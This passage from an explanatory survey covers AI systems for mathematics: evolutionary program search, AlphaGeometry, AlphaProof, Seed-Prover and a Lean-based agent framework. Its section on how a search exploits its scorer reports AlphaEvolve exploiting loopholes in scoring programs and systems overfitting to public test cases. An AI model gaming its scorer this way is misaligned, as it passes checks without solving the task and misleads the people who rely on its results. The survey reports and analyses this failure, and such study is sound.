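| Circles packed in a square (higher) | 2.6340 | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems, and repeated sampling did so on four. ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem because of the cost. Both simple methods beat it on eight of ten programming contest problems.

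This is good evidence against ShinkaEvolve's extra machinery, but weaker evidence against AlphaEvolve's. On four of the six problems in the table, neither simple method reached the old record. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert help, so the comparison can't show whether its search method made the difference. Sequential sampling also builds on earlier programs, which fits Novikov and colleagues' finding that starting from scratch each time works less well. *CodeEvolve* (2025), another open-source system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems using freely available models, so the strongest commercial models are not always necessary.

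The information people give the system can matter more than its search method. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing circles includes expert hints. It reached its best published result in all three runs with the hints, but in only one of three without them. Gideoni and colleagues also restated the uncertainty inequality so that the search covered more functions and the score was easier to improve. All three methods then reached 0.3482. The old statement had allowed an improvement of 0.0002, and the new one added 0.0039.

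Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, recorded 121 runs of 100 steps each, across four such systems. The best program was typically only four to six edits away from the starting one, so most steps did not contribute to it. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines the model added were exact copies of lines it had deleted earlier.

The researchers also took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and let a conventional optimiser adjust only the numbers in them, with 24 trials per program. In 13 of 15 cases, this matched or beat the best score of the whole run. In one case, the full run had reached 0.521, while tuning an earlier program reached 0.886. The sample is small, but it suggests that language models spend much of the later search on work that ordinary numerical software does better.

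### Why the score must be graded

Suppose an improvement takes 15 successive changes, as the matrix result did, and the model gets each one right with probability 0.1. The search needs about 150 attempts if the score rises after every correct change, because it can keep each one, but about 10¹⁵ if the score rises only when all 15 are in place. Real changes are not independent or equally hard, but this difference explains why FunSearch and AlphaEvolve need a score that rewards partial progress.

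Romera-Paredes and colleagues therefore excluded theorem proving, where a proof is either complete or not. Google DeepMind has since included an evolutionary proof agent in AlphaProof Nexus. Researchers can sometimes turn an all-or-nothing goal into a graded one. The number of multiplications in a matrix algorithm can only fall by whole numbers, so AlphaEvolve's score also counted how many random starting points reached the lowest number found. For a problem that requires cylinders to all touch each other, Georgiev and colleagues scored the distances between cylinders, which worked better than they expected counting contacts would.

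A program must also be able to compute the score without human help, which rules out questions that need experiments by hand. FunSearch also needed scoring to take at most 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve tries far fewer candidates than FunSearch, so according to Novikov and colleagues it can spend around 100 hours of computing on each one, spread over many machines.

### How a search exploits its scorer

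Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve find loopholes in its scoring programs. For example, some problems ask for a function that is never negative, but a scoring program can check only a finite number of points. If it checks every multiple of 0.1, the function cos(20π*x*) passes because it equals 1 at all of them, even though it equals −1 halfway between them. If negative values improve the score, the search will drift towards functions like this.

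A scorer with a loophole is worse than one that accepts 5% of wrong answers at random. An answer that exploits the loophole often scores higher than any valid one, so the search keeps it and builds on it. Better language models don't remove the problem, and may find loopholes sooner. Fixing it requires a stricter scorer, such as one that proves the function stays above zero between the tested points.

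Scores can also be misleading even when programs exploit no loophole. Pelleriti and colleagues retested contest programs from four systems on hidden cases and found that two of the systems had overfitted to the public cases on at least 30% of the problems. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's public score rose while its rating on the hidden cases fell by 1,610 points.

People have to write the scorer and notice when it fails. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, users need to supply working starting code and their own measures of success. Georgiev and colleagues report that preparing a problem usually took no more than a few hours, but they also found that experts in a problem got much better results than other users. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, reports that subject experts worked for many months to find the constraints and scores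 that led to valid solutions.

Georgiev and colleagues concluded that AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions within reach of known ideas, but is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight. General language models have begun to solve some hard construction problems without this kind of search. In *Autonomous disproofs of the Erdős unit distance conjecture with GPT-5.5 Pro*, Huang (2026) used only prompts asking the model to brainstorm, write and review a proof, and reports a "correct or essentially correct" disproof in all eight trials.

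## AlphaGeometry: a deduction engine guided by a language model

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve need a score that rewards partial progress, and an unfinished proof rarely has one. AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system for plane geometry, does not need such a score because a symbolic deduction engine does nearly all of the reasoning. The engine derives everything it can from the facts of a problem. A small language model contributes only when the engine can derive nothing more, and it only suggests additions to the diagram.

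### The engine and the missing point

The deduction engine in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) consists of two programs that take turns. The first applies rules of the form "if X, then Y" to every set of points that fits them. The second writes equalities between angles, lengths and ratios as equations and combines them by elimination. From *a* − *b* = *b* − *c* and *d* − *c* = *a* − *d*, for example, it finds that *b* = *d*, because 2*b* and 2*d* both equal *a* + *c*. Taking logarithms turns ratios into differences, so the same method works for them. Each program passes its new facts to the other until neither can add any, which usually takes a few seconds.

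Trinh and colleagues illustrate the method with a triangle ABC in which AB = AC, where the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. The deduction engine cannot prove this from AB = AC alone, so it stops. The language model then adds a point D, the midpoint of BC, and the engine restarts with two new facts, that BD = DC and that D lies on BC. Triangles ABD and ACD now have three pairs of equal sides (AB and AC, BD and DC, and the shared side AD), so their angles at B and C are equal. Because D lies on BC, these are also the base angles of the original triangle.

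Everything except the choice of D is mechanical. The engine's rules only relate points already in the diagram, and infinitely many points could be added. Harder problems need several added points, and AlphaGeometry's proof of Problem 3 from the 2015 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students, uses three.

AlphaGeometry tries many of the language model's suggestions, so the first need not be right. It has the model generate 32 constructions, runs the deduction engine on each, and keeps up to 512 sequences of constructions that the model rates most probable. It then extends each sequence in 32 ways, to a depth of at most 16. A bad suggestion wastes computing time but cannot make a proof wrong, provided the engine is correct.

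### Training without human proofs

Few human geometry proofs exist in a form that a computer can check, so Trinh and colleagues generated their own proofs. A program built nearly a billion random diagrams, adding one object at a time, such as a midpoint or the centre of a circle. The engine deduced every fact it could about each diagram. For each fact, a traceback program followed the deductions backwards to find which premises the proof needed. Those premises and the fact became a theorem, with the steps between them as its proof.

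So far this would teach a model to deduce, which the engine already does better. To get examples of added points, the program compared the points a proof uses with the points the theorem mentions. Suppose that in triangle ABC, D is the foot of the perpendicular from B to AC, E is the foot of the perpendicular from C to AB, and H is where these perpendiculars cross. The engine deduces that AH is perpendicular to BC, so all three heights of the triangle meet at H. Its proof uses D and E, because the right angles there put B, C, D and E on one circle and A, E, H and D on another.

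The theorem can be stated without D and E, since H is the point for which BH is perpendicular to AC and CH is perpendicular to AB. The program therefore moves D and E out of the premises and into the proof, as two constructions for the model to learn.

Generating the data took 100,000 processors three days, or about 820 processor-years. This produced 100 million distinct theorems, of which 9 million needed at least one added point. None of the 100 million matched a test problem. The language model has 151 million parameters, about a fiftieth as many as the smallest Llama 3.1 model. It trained first on all the proofs and then on only the 9 million with added points.

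### The test on 30 olympiad problems

Trinh and colleagues tested the system on 30 IMO problems from 2000 onward, which they translated by hand into its formal language. They left out problems that the language could not express, such as geometric inequalities.

| Method | Problems solved out of 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, writing whole proofs in ordinary language | 0 |
| Engine with rules only | 7 |
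| Wu's method, an algebraic technique from 1978 | 10 |
| Full engine, with rules and algebra | 14 |
| Full engine, with added points from GPT-4 | 15 |
| Full engine, with hand-written heuristics for adding points | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry, trained only on the 9 million proofs with added points | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry, without the second stage of training | 23 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

The engine solved 11 more problems with the trained model than it did alone, four more with hand-written heuristics, and one more with GPT-4. The heuristics had a fair amount of computing power, with 250 parallel processes trying different points for an hour and a half. The GPT-4 result shows that a general model of that time was of little use for suggesting points.

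Most of the 100 million proofs contain no added points, yet AlphaGeometry solved four fewer problems when these proofs were left out of the training data. Trinh and colleagues' explanation is that an added point is useful only if the engine can do something with it, and the model learns what the engine can do by learning to predict its deductions.

AlphaGeometry still beat the deduction engine with heuristics when it had less training data or a smaller search. It solved 21 problems with a fifth of the training data, 21 when it kept eight sequences of constructions instead of 512, and about the same number when it searched to a depth of two instead of 16. The gap was narrower on a larger set of 231 mostly easier problems, where AlphaGeometry solved 98.7% and the engine with heuristics solved 92.2%.

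### AlphaGeometry 2

In *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) changed almost every part of the system. The old language could not describe a moving point, a sum of angles or a question such as "find the angle". The new language can, so it can express 88% of the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, up from 66%.

The engine became more than 300 times faster, with its average time on a set of 25 hard problems falling from 1,180 seconds to 3.4. It could also now handle two names for one point. To help show that lines *a* and *b* cross on a certain circle, for example, the model can add a new point where *a* meets the circle. It may be easier for the engine to prove that this point also lies on *b*, in which case the new point and the crossing must be the same.

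The language model is now based on Google's Gemini and trained on about 300 million theorems, half of which include added points. Before suggesting anything, it receives a list of what the engine has already derived, what it could derive if the goal were true, and what else appears to hold from measurements of the diagram. Several searches with different settings run at once and share any facts they prove about the original problem.

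AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42 of the 50 problems in a set that covers every IMO geometry problem from 2000 to 2024. The first version solved 27, the new deduction engine alone solved 16, and an average gold medallist would solve 40.9. AlphaGeometry 2 also solved 20 of 30 problems chosen from the hardest that experts had nominated for the IMO but that never appeared there. This second test may be a better measure of its strength, because the designers extended its formal language with the well-known IMO problems in mind.

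According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), AlphaGeometry 2 solved that year's geometry problem in 19 seconds after people translated it into the system's formal language. The task was to prove that two angles add up to 180°, which the first version's language could not express. The proof added one point, E, chosen so that angle AEB is a right angle.

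Search still mattered a lot. Using only the language model's most probable suggestion, the system solved two of the 26 IMO problems that need added points. With 32 varied samples but no search building on them, it solved nine. Training mattered less than one might expect, since a single model with one search solved 27 of the 50 problems after about 200 million tokens of training.

Chervonyi and colleagues also asked the language model to write whole proofs without the engine. Most of its steps were correct, but it produced no complete proof. Even a small error rate per step can spoil a long proof. The researchers saw the correct steps as a sign that language models might one day work without such tools, but still considered tools essential until models stop hallucinating and run faster. OpenAI's o1 and a Gemini reasoning model solved none of the 50 problems in the researchers' comparison,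 although later general models have written olympiad solutions in ordinary language.

### Solvers without a neural network

Wu's method, which the Chinese mathematician Wu Wenjun published in 1978, turns geometry into algebra and needs no added points. For the isosceles triangle, put B at (0, 0), C at (1, 0) and A at (*x*, *y*). AB = AC means that

*x*² + *y*² = (*x* − 1)² + *y*², which simplifies to 2*x* − 1 = 0.

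The base angles are equal when *y*/*x* = *y*/(1 − *x*), or

*y*(1 − 2*x*) = 0.

The left side of the second equation is the left side of the first multiplied by −*y*, so the second holds whenever the first does. For larger problems, Wu's method arranges the equations so that each one introduces a new unknown, then eliminates the unknowns from the conclusion one at a time. If this reduces the conclusion to 0 = 0, the theorem is true except perhaps in degenerate cases, such as a triangle whose corners all lie on one line, and the method lists those cases too.

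In theory, Wu's method settles all 30 test problems, but the polynomials can grow until the computer runs out of memory, and a person can't easily follow the resulting proof. Trinh and colleagues credited the method with ten problems. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, ran it again on a laptop and solved 15, 14 of them in less than five seconds each, even though their software could not express four of the 30.

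AlphaGeometry had failed to solve two of the 15. Wu's method and AlphaGeometry's engine together solved 21, with no neural network and five minutes per problem. That is three more than the heuristics solved and not far below the average silver medallist's 22.9. Wu's method and the full AlphaGeometry together solved 27, compared with 25.9 for an average gold medallist.

Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, wrote an engine about 20 times faster than AlphaGeometry's and added points at random, up to 4,096 times per problem. The engine alone solved 15 of the 30 problems. Adding random points raised that to 25, the score Trinh and colleagues had reported for AlphaGeometry.

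Their full system, HAGeo, replaces most of the random choices by measuring the diagram and looking for points with an unexpected property, such as a midpoint that lies on a circle or a point where three lines cross. Such coincidences often indicate a hidden theorem. HAGeo adds up to six of these points per attempt and solved 28 of the 30 problems.

Thirty problems are too few to tell good systems apart, so Duan and colleagues collected 409 more, with difficulty ratings from users of a mathematics platform. The table shows the percentage each system solved.

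| Difficulty | Problems | AlphaGeometry, reduced search | Random points, 2,048 attempts | HAGeo, 2,048 attempts | HAGeo, 8,192 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 161 | 73.3 | 78.9 | 87.6 | 92.5 |
| 3–4 | 112 | 39.3 | 55.4 | 77.7 | 83.0 |
| 4–5 | 71 | 18.3 | 18.3 | 40.8 | 50.7 |
| 5–6 | 43 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 11.6 | 16.3 |
| 6–7 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| All | 409 | 43.3 | 49.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |

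The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaGeometry. Duan and colleagues cut its search to about a thirty-second of the original size so that its slow engine could finish within an hour and a half on 64 processor cores. They also did not test AlphaGeometry 2, which has a fast engine of its own and solved all 30 of the original problems. Their results are good evidence that a faster engine and better rules of thumb can do most of what the first AlphaGeometry's network did. Nobody tested what a trained network would add to HAGeo's engine.

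*GenesisGeo* (2025) argues for keeping a neural network because purely symbolic search becomes inefficient as the number of added points grows, much as unguided program search does with longer programs. HAGeo's results fit this argument, since making four times as many attempts solved only three more of the 65 hardest problems, those rated 5 or above.

Networks can also run on modest hardware. TongGeometry, the system in *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (2024), solves all 30 problems with neural guidance and 18 without. It took at most 38 minutes per problem on 32 processor cores and one consumer graphics card. Networks don't always need 100 million training examples, either. *Euclid-Omni* (2026) reports solving 22 of the 30 after fine-tuning a seven-billion-parameter model, already trained on mathematics, on only 100,000 synthetic problems. The general models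 GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to suggest points for the same solver, helped mainly on easier problems that need at most one added point.

Duan and colleagues also say they found an error in one of AlphaGeometry's 25 proofs, for Problem 1 of the 2020 IMO. One step assumes without proof that three points lie on a line. They therefore credit AlphaGeometry with 24 problems, and they suspect that a bug in the engine caused the error. To guard against similar errors, they had an IMO gold medallist read their own system's proofs.

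Researchers have replaced the network with heuristics, random choices and algebra, and still reached or approached medal level. All of the strongest systems here kept an exact engine. As of 2025, these results support the design version of the hybrid thesis for olympiad geometry, but they support purely symbolic AI in this domain almost as well.

### Why the method is hard to transfer

Trinh and colleagues list four things needed to apply their method in another field: a formal way to represent its objects, a program that generates random premises, an engine that deduces their consequences, and a traceback procedure. All four are unusually easy to provide for plane geometry. A compact set of rules covers most of what olympiad problems need, and the number of possible facts is limited. For example, a diagram with 20 points has 1,140 sets of three points that could lie on a line and 4,845 sets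 of four that could lie on a circle. An engine can therefore keep deducing until its rules yield no new facts.

In arithmetic, by contrast, one can derive endless equations from any equation between whole numbers, for instance by repeatedly adding 1 to both sides. Wu's method can in principle decide any geometric statement that consists of equations, but mathematicians have proved that no procedure can decide every statement about whole numbers. Sinha and colleagues compared olympiad geometry to a chess endgame, in which little room for manoeuvre remains.

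The rule set is not complete even within geometry. AlphaGeometry 2's language cannot express inequalities, three-dimensional figures or problems with an arbitrary number of points. The system also failed on two problems from 2018 and 2023 that it could express. People solve these with more advanced techniques that the engine lacks. Translating problems into the formal language is another obstacle, although Gemini correctly translated 33 of the 44 problems that the language can express.

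Outside mathematics, the first ingredient is often missing. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) uses AlphaGeometry as an example of how a formal language and solver can turn reasoning into a search over steps that a program can check. It proposes building similar formal structures for fields such as medicine and law, and training small specialised models on them. AlphaGeometry's success is weak evidence of how well that would work, because most of medicine's rules, unlike geometry's, are inexact.

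A general formal language does not remove the difficulty either. The AlphaProof paper, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, reports that Lean's library had gaps in plane geometry, including incircles and congruence, so many problems were impractical even to state. Google DeepMind therefore used AlphaGeometry 2 for the geometry problem at the 2024 IMO and AlphaProof for the rest, and the two systems together reached silver-medal standard.

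## AlphaProof: reinforcement learning inside a proof checker

AlphaGeometry's engine can derive almost everything an olympiad geometry problem needs, but algebra and number theory have no comparable engine. AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in July 2024, therefore works in Lean, a formal language that can express nearly any mathematics. Lean checks the steps of a proof, but a neural network has to learn which steps to try.

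### A two-line proof

The following Lean code proves that if a real number *x* equals 3, then *x* × *x* equals 9.

```
theorem square (x : ℝ) (h : x = 3) : x * x = 9 := by
  rw [h]
  norm_num
```

The first line introduces *x* as a real number, gives the name *h* to the assumption that *x* = 3, and states the claim, `x * x = 9`. Lean users call the claim that remains to be proved the goal.

The other two lines are the proof. Each is a tactic, a command that changes the goal. The tactic `rw [h]` uses the assumption *h* to replace every *x* in the goal with 3, so the goal becomes `3 * 3 = 9`. The tactic `norm_num` does the arithmetic, which leaves no goal and completes the proof. A tactic that does not apply produces an error and leaves the goal unchanged.

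Each tactic builds a detailed logical proof in the background, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. A faulty tactic therefore can't get a false theorem accepted, as long as the kernel is correct.

The kernel guarantees only that the formal statement follows from its assumptions and Lean's axioms. People still have to check that the formal statement means the same as the original problem. For example, Lean's subtraction on natural numbers never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and a translator who forgets this may state a different theorem. Contradictory assumptions are worse, because any statement follows from *x* = 3 and *x* = 4 together.

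Lean also accepts pointless steps. AlphaProof's solution to an integral from the Putnam competition, a contest for North American undergraduates, includes a separate case in which there are no real numbers. And a proof may stop working when Lean's tactics change. In *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (2025), a thread for Lean users opened by Wieser, one of AlphaProof's developers, a reader reported that a printed proof now produced an error. Another user explained that one of the proof's tactics had changed substantially, and Wieser pointed to the Lean version the paper had used.

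### Choosing the next tactic

AlphaProof's proof of Problem 2 from the 2020 IMO also has just two steps. The problem takes four numbers *a* ≥ *b* ≥ *c* ≥ *d* > 0 that add up to 1, and asks for a proof that

(*a* + 2*b* + 3*c* + 4*d*) *a*ᵃ*b*ᵇ*c*ᶜ*d*ᵈ < 1.

The first step applies a theorem about weighted averages from Lean's library, which implies that *a*ᵃ*b*ᵇ*c*ᶜ*d*ᵈ is at most *a*² + *b*² + *c*² + *d*². It is then enough to show that (*a* + 2*b* + 3*c* + 4*d*)(*a*² + *b*² + *c*² + *d*²) is less than 1. The second step calls `nlinarith`, a tactic that looks for a combination of known facts that implies an inequality. AlphaProof gives it the cubes of *a* − *b*, *b* − *c*, *c* − *d* and 1 − *a* as hints.

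The network chose the theorem and the hints, and a conventional program did the algebra. AlphaProof thus relies on symbolic machinery both in the kernel that checks the proof and in the tactics that carry out its steps.

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, published in *Nature* in November 2025, and its supplement describe the system in detail. The network has three billion parameters, fewer than half as many as the smallest Llama 3.1 model. Given a goal, it proposes tactics and estimates how hard the rest of the proof will be. Lean runs the proposed tactics, and the resulting goals become branches of a tree.

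The search through this tree comes from the board-game program AlphaZero. AlphaZero decides which branch to explore next by choosing the move with the highest value of

*Q* + *c* × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*),

where *Q* is how promising the move has looked so far, *P* is the probability the network gives it, *N* is the number of visits to the current position, *n* is the number of times the search has tried this move, and *c* is a constant. AlphaProof uses a variant of this rule. Suppose that *c* is 1 and the search has visited a goal nine times. It has tried tactic A eight times, with *Q* = 0.6 and *P* = 0.5, which gives a total of 0.77. It has tried tactic B once, with *Q* = 0.5 and *P* = 0.3, which gives 0.95. The search tries B next, even though A has looked better so far.

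Unlike a move in a board game, a tactic in a proof can split one goal into several, such as one for even numbers and one for odd numbers. The search needs only one successful tactic for each goal, but it must prove every goal that the tactic creates.

AlphaProof normally samples six tactics for each goal, so ten steps allow about 60 million sequences of tactics. An attempt during training gets at most 16,000 simulations, each of which extends the search tree by one step. The search therefore has little chance of finding a proof unless the network ranks good tactics highly.

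### Eighty million statements without proofs

People have written too few Lean proofs to train such a network well. After general pre-training on 300 billion tokens, AlphaProof's network learned from only about 300,000 pairs of goals and tactics in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

To get more practice material, Google DeepMind fine-tuned a Gemini model to translate a million problem statements from English into the formal language Lean, a process called autoformalisation. Thomas Hubert, one of the project's leaders, described this in a briefing covered by Axios' *Google DeepMind AI becoming a math whiz* (2024). Nature Asia's *A mathematics medal-worthy AI system* (2025) reports that this produced 80 million Lean statements, or about 80 for each original problem.

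The translations did not come with proofs, and a language model is bound to get some of them wrong. A wrong translation can still be useful for training. If the translator omits the condition that *n* is positive, the statement may become false because it fails for *n* = 0. AlphaProof can then practice by proving the statement false, and Lean can check that proof too. AlphaProof tries to disprove statements in half of its training attempts.

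A component called the matchmaker selects which statements to attempt and sets the number of simulations for each attempt. It gives full weight to statements labelled "interesting", presumably those the network can prove only some of the time. Undecided statements get a tenth of that weight, fully proved ones a thousandth, and disproved ones none. The first attempt at a statement gets 250 simulations, and each failure raises the allowance by 17%, up to a limit of 16,000, which is reached after 27 failures.

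When the search finds a proof, training makes the network more likely to choose the tactics in it. This helps the search prove harder statements, and the network then trains on those proofs. A tenth of the training data in this phase still comes from human proofs in Mathlib.

### Training on a single problem

AlphaProof repeats the whole process on each of the hardest problems. It generates many variants of the problem, up to millions, and trains on them until it can prove the original. If the problem concerns all whole numbers, for example, an easier variant might cover only even numbers. Google DeepMind calls this test-time reinforcement learning.

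The table shows the percentage of past competition problems that AlphaProof solved with different amounts of computation per problem. A TPU-day is one day of work by a TPU, one of Google's AI chips.

| Competition and subject | Search, 2 TPU-minutes | Search, 12 TPU-hours | Test-time training, 50 TPU-days | Test-time training, 500 TPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO, algebra | 44.8 | 53.1 | 67.9 | 72.6 |
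| IMO, number theory | 38.6 | 61.3 | 70.3 | 75.7 |
| IMO, combinatorics | 11.2 | 13.5 | 17.6 | 20.3 |
| Putnam, algebra | 26.9 | 41.2 | 48.7 | 61.5 |
| Putnam, analysis | 40.1 | 43.0 | 51.8 | 64.3 |
| Putnam, linear algebra | 16.5 | 16.7 | 27.8 | 38.9 |
| Putnam, number theory | 27.2 | 39.5 | 57.6 | 66.7 |
| Putnam, geometry | 4.3 | 39.5 | 30.0 | 35.0 |

Geometry is the only subject where test-time training did worse than search. The 39.5% for geometry is also the same as the number theory figure, so it may be a misprint.

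Test-time training helped most clearly in linear algebra, where it raised the score by 11 points at 50 TPU-days and by 22 at 500. Searching for 360 times as long raised it by only 0.2 points. In five of the seven subjects other than geometry, moving from 12 TPU-hours of search to 50 TPU-days of test-time training raised the score more per doubling of computation than the longer search had. The exceptions were IMO number theory and Putnam algebra.

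The supplement does not report a run that spent 50 TPU-days on search alone, so some of the gain in these figures may come from the extra computation rather than the training.

### The 2024 olympiad

At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved two algebra problems (Problems 1 and 6) and one number theory problem (Problem 2). AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, and Joseph Myers, chair of the problem selection committee, gave all four solutions full marks. According to Google DeepMind, the combined score was 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. Of the 609 contestants, 58 won gold. Contestants can earn partial credit on problems they don't fully solve, but the two systems earned none.

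Problem 6 was the hardest, and only five contestants solved it. Chen (2024), in *IMO 2024 Solution Notes*, gives its wording. It calls a function *f* from rational numbers to rational numbers "aquaesulian" if, for every *x* and *y*, at least one of these equations holds:

*f*(*x* + *f*(*y*)) = *f*(*x*) + *y* or *f*(*f*(*x*) + *y*) = *x* + *f*(*y*).

The task is to find the largest number of different values that *f*(*r*) + *f*(−*r*) can take for a single function of this kind. The answer is 2. For *f*(*x*) = 2⌊*x*⌋ − *x*, where ⌊*x*⌋ is *x* rounded down, the sum is 0 when *r* is a whole number and −2 otherwise. A full proof needs an example like this one and an argument that no such function gives more than two values.

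Lean can only check a statement that already contains the answer, so the formal version of Problem 6 includes the number 2, which had to be guessed first. According to a passage of the AlphaProof paper quoted in the thread that Wieser opened, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could also run Python, produced hundreds of candidate answers, and the right answer was among them for every problem that asked for one. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove the candidates. Reasoning in ordinary language thus supplied the guesses and the training statements, while the prover wrote only Lean.

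Gemini had translated the training problems into Lean, but the researchers translated the contest problems by hand. A bad translation wastes only a little computation during training, but at a contest it can lead to a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

Contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. Google DeepMind's systems solved one problem within minutes but needed up to three days for the others. During that time, AlphaProof trained on variants of the contest problems. The result shows that the method can find olympiad proofs, but not that it could have won a silver medal under the rules students follow.

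### Seed-Prover and the 2025 olympiad

A year later, the Chinese technology company ByteDance entered a Lean prover that used much more informal reasoning. *Seed-Prover* (2025) describes a language model that writes a long chain of thought and then a whole proof, whereas AlphaProof writes one tactic at a time. ByteDance's researchers argue that tactic-by-tactic proving is often too fine-grained for high-level reasoning, and report that earlier models that combined whole proofs with long chains of thought did substantially better.

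Seed-Prover builds its proofs from lemmas, smaller results that help prove the main one. To prove that 1 + 2 = 3, it might first prove 1 + 1 = 2 and 1 + (1 + 1) = 3, then combine them. If the main proof fails, the lemmas that Lean accepted remain available to later attempts. In training, Seed-Prover gets a reward of 1 for a complete proof and 0 otherwise. Its training prompts include a random mixture of hints and proofs in ordinary language, proved and failed lemmas, earlier attempts and Lean's error messages, so it learns to use all of them.

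ByteDance runs Seed-Prover at three levels of effort. At the lightest, the model revises each proof up to 8 to 16 times using Lean's error messages. With these revisions, it proved Problem 2 of the 2022 IMO on a budget equivalent to at most 256 whole proofs, compared with 8,192 without them. The middle level also works separately on difficult lemmas that the main attempt could not prove. It solved 331 of 657 Putnam problems, compared with 201 at the light level and 86 for the best earlier system.

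At its highest setting, Seed-Prover starts by proposing about 5,000 possible facts about the problem, such as that an unknown function never takes the same value twice. It tries to prove or disprove each one. After several days it has several thousand proved facts and passes a few hundred of the most useful to the main proof. The facts that were hardest to prove are often the crucial ones. AlphaProof stores what it learns about a hard problem in the network's weights, while Seed-Prover stores it as a library of text that Lean has checked.

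At the 2025 IMO, people again translated the problems, and a general reasoning model, Seed1.6-Thinking, suggested answers for problems that asked for one. ByteDance solved four of the six problems by the deadline: Problem 2 with a separate geometry engine, Problem 5 at the middle level, and Problems 3 and 4 at the highest. It proved Problem 1 after the deadline.

ByteDance's paper also lists a Gemini model that solved five problems in the same contest using ordinary language. Reaching this level therefore no longer required an exact checker at run time, though one may have been used in training.

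On past olympiad problems, ByteDance's Seed-Prover solved 72 of 85 in algebra (85%), 42 of 55 in number theory (76%) and 7 of 14 in combinatorics (50%). AlphaProof, at 500 TPU-days, solved 73%, 76% and 20%. However, the two systems were tested on different sets of problems, and most of Seed-Prover's came from existing collections of formal statements, which may favour problems that are easy to express in Lean.

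The two systems provide mixed evidence for the absorption view. Seed-Prover replaced AlphaProof's hand-designed tree search with a chain of thought and a loop of revisions, so a trained model now does what a symbolic search used to do. But it still depends on Lean for its reward in training and for error messages when it runs. ByteDance says it relies on Lean because even people struggle to check a long proof in ordinary language, which makes it hard to reward a model for writing one.

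### Libraries, definitions and cost

The gaps in Lean's geometry library also affected ByteDance, which has a separate engine, Seed-Geometry, that works much like AlphaGeometry. Once people had formalised the 2025 geometry problem, Seed-Geometry solved it in two seconds.

Lean can also make easy problems hard. Some of the hardest problems that Seed-Prover solved on MiniF2F, a collection of competition problems, came from a multiple-choice contest for American school students. They are fairly simple to solve in words, but they require counting the roots of a polynomial or applying Vieta's formulas, which link the roots to the coefficients, and both steps take a lot of work in Lean.

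Combinatorics is even harder because its problems often involve newly defined objects. In Problem 5 of the 2024 IMO, one of the two that AlphaProof failed to solve, the task is to find how many attempts a snail needs to be certain of reaching the last row of a board with hidden monsters. A translator has to define the board, the snail's paths and what counts as a strategy, and Lean's library has no theorems about such strategies. Seed-Prover solved only 30 of the 100 problems in CombiBench, a combinatorics collection with many newly defined concepts.

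New definitions may be less of an obstacle when useful results about them already exist. MiniCTX-v2 contains theorems from recent Lean projects in areas such as high-energy physics and number theory, along with the definitions and lemmas already written around them, which an olympiad problem about a snail lacks. Seed-Prover solved 81.8% of these theorems at its lightest level, while OpenAI's general model o4-mini solved 44.3% with eight attempts per theorem.

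Compute is also a limit. At 500 TPU-days per problem, a set of 100 problems would occupy 1,000 TPUs for 50 days. Almost all of that compute goes into finding a proof, and checking a finished one takes little by comparison. ByteDance considers Lean far cheaper than human experts and more reliable than language models as a judge of proofs.

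## General language models working with a proof checker

AlphaProof and Seed-Prover both depend on networks trained specially to write Lean. By 2026 some developers had dropped this training and let a commercial language model edit a Lean file and read the error messages. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026), Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues used AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind framework, to try this approach on open research problems and compare it with more elaborate designs.

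### A loop of edits and error messages

AlphaProof Nexus starts from a Lean file that states a theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof. Lean accepts `sorry` as a stand-in for any missing step, so a file can compile while parts of the proof are still unwritten. The agent has to remove every `sorry` without changing the theorem.

The basic agent uses Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general model, which reasons about the problem, replaces part of the file, reads Lean's errors and tries again. If a `sorry` remains when the conversation ends, the model adds a comment recording its findings, and a new conversation starts from that file. Many copies of the agent work independently on the same problem. A separate program checks that no copy has altered the theorem or added an axiom.

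A second agent can also send missing steps to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof or a report of failure. AlphaProof runs here in a low-compute search mode, without training on the problem.

A third agent adds an evolutionary search like AlphaEvolve's, in which copies of the agent build on each other's partial proofs. Because Lean can't measure how promising an unfinished proof is, a cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, ranks partial proofs seven at a time by plausibility, clarity and novelty. The system then turns these rankings into ratings like those used in chess. The full agent uses both AlphaProof and the evolutionary search.

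### Erdős problem 125

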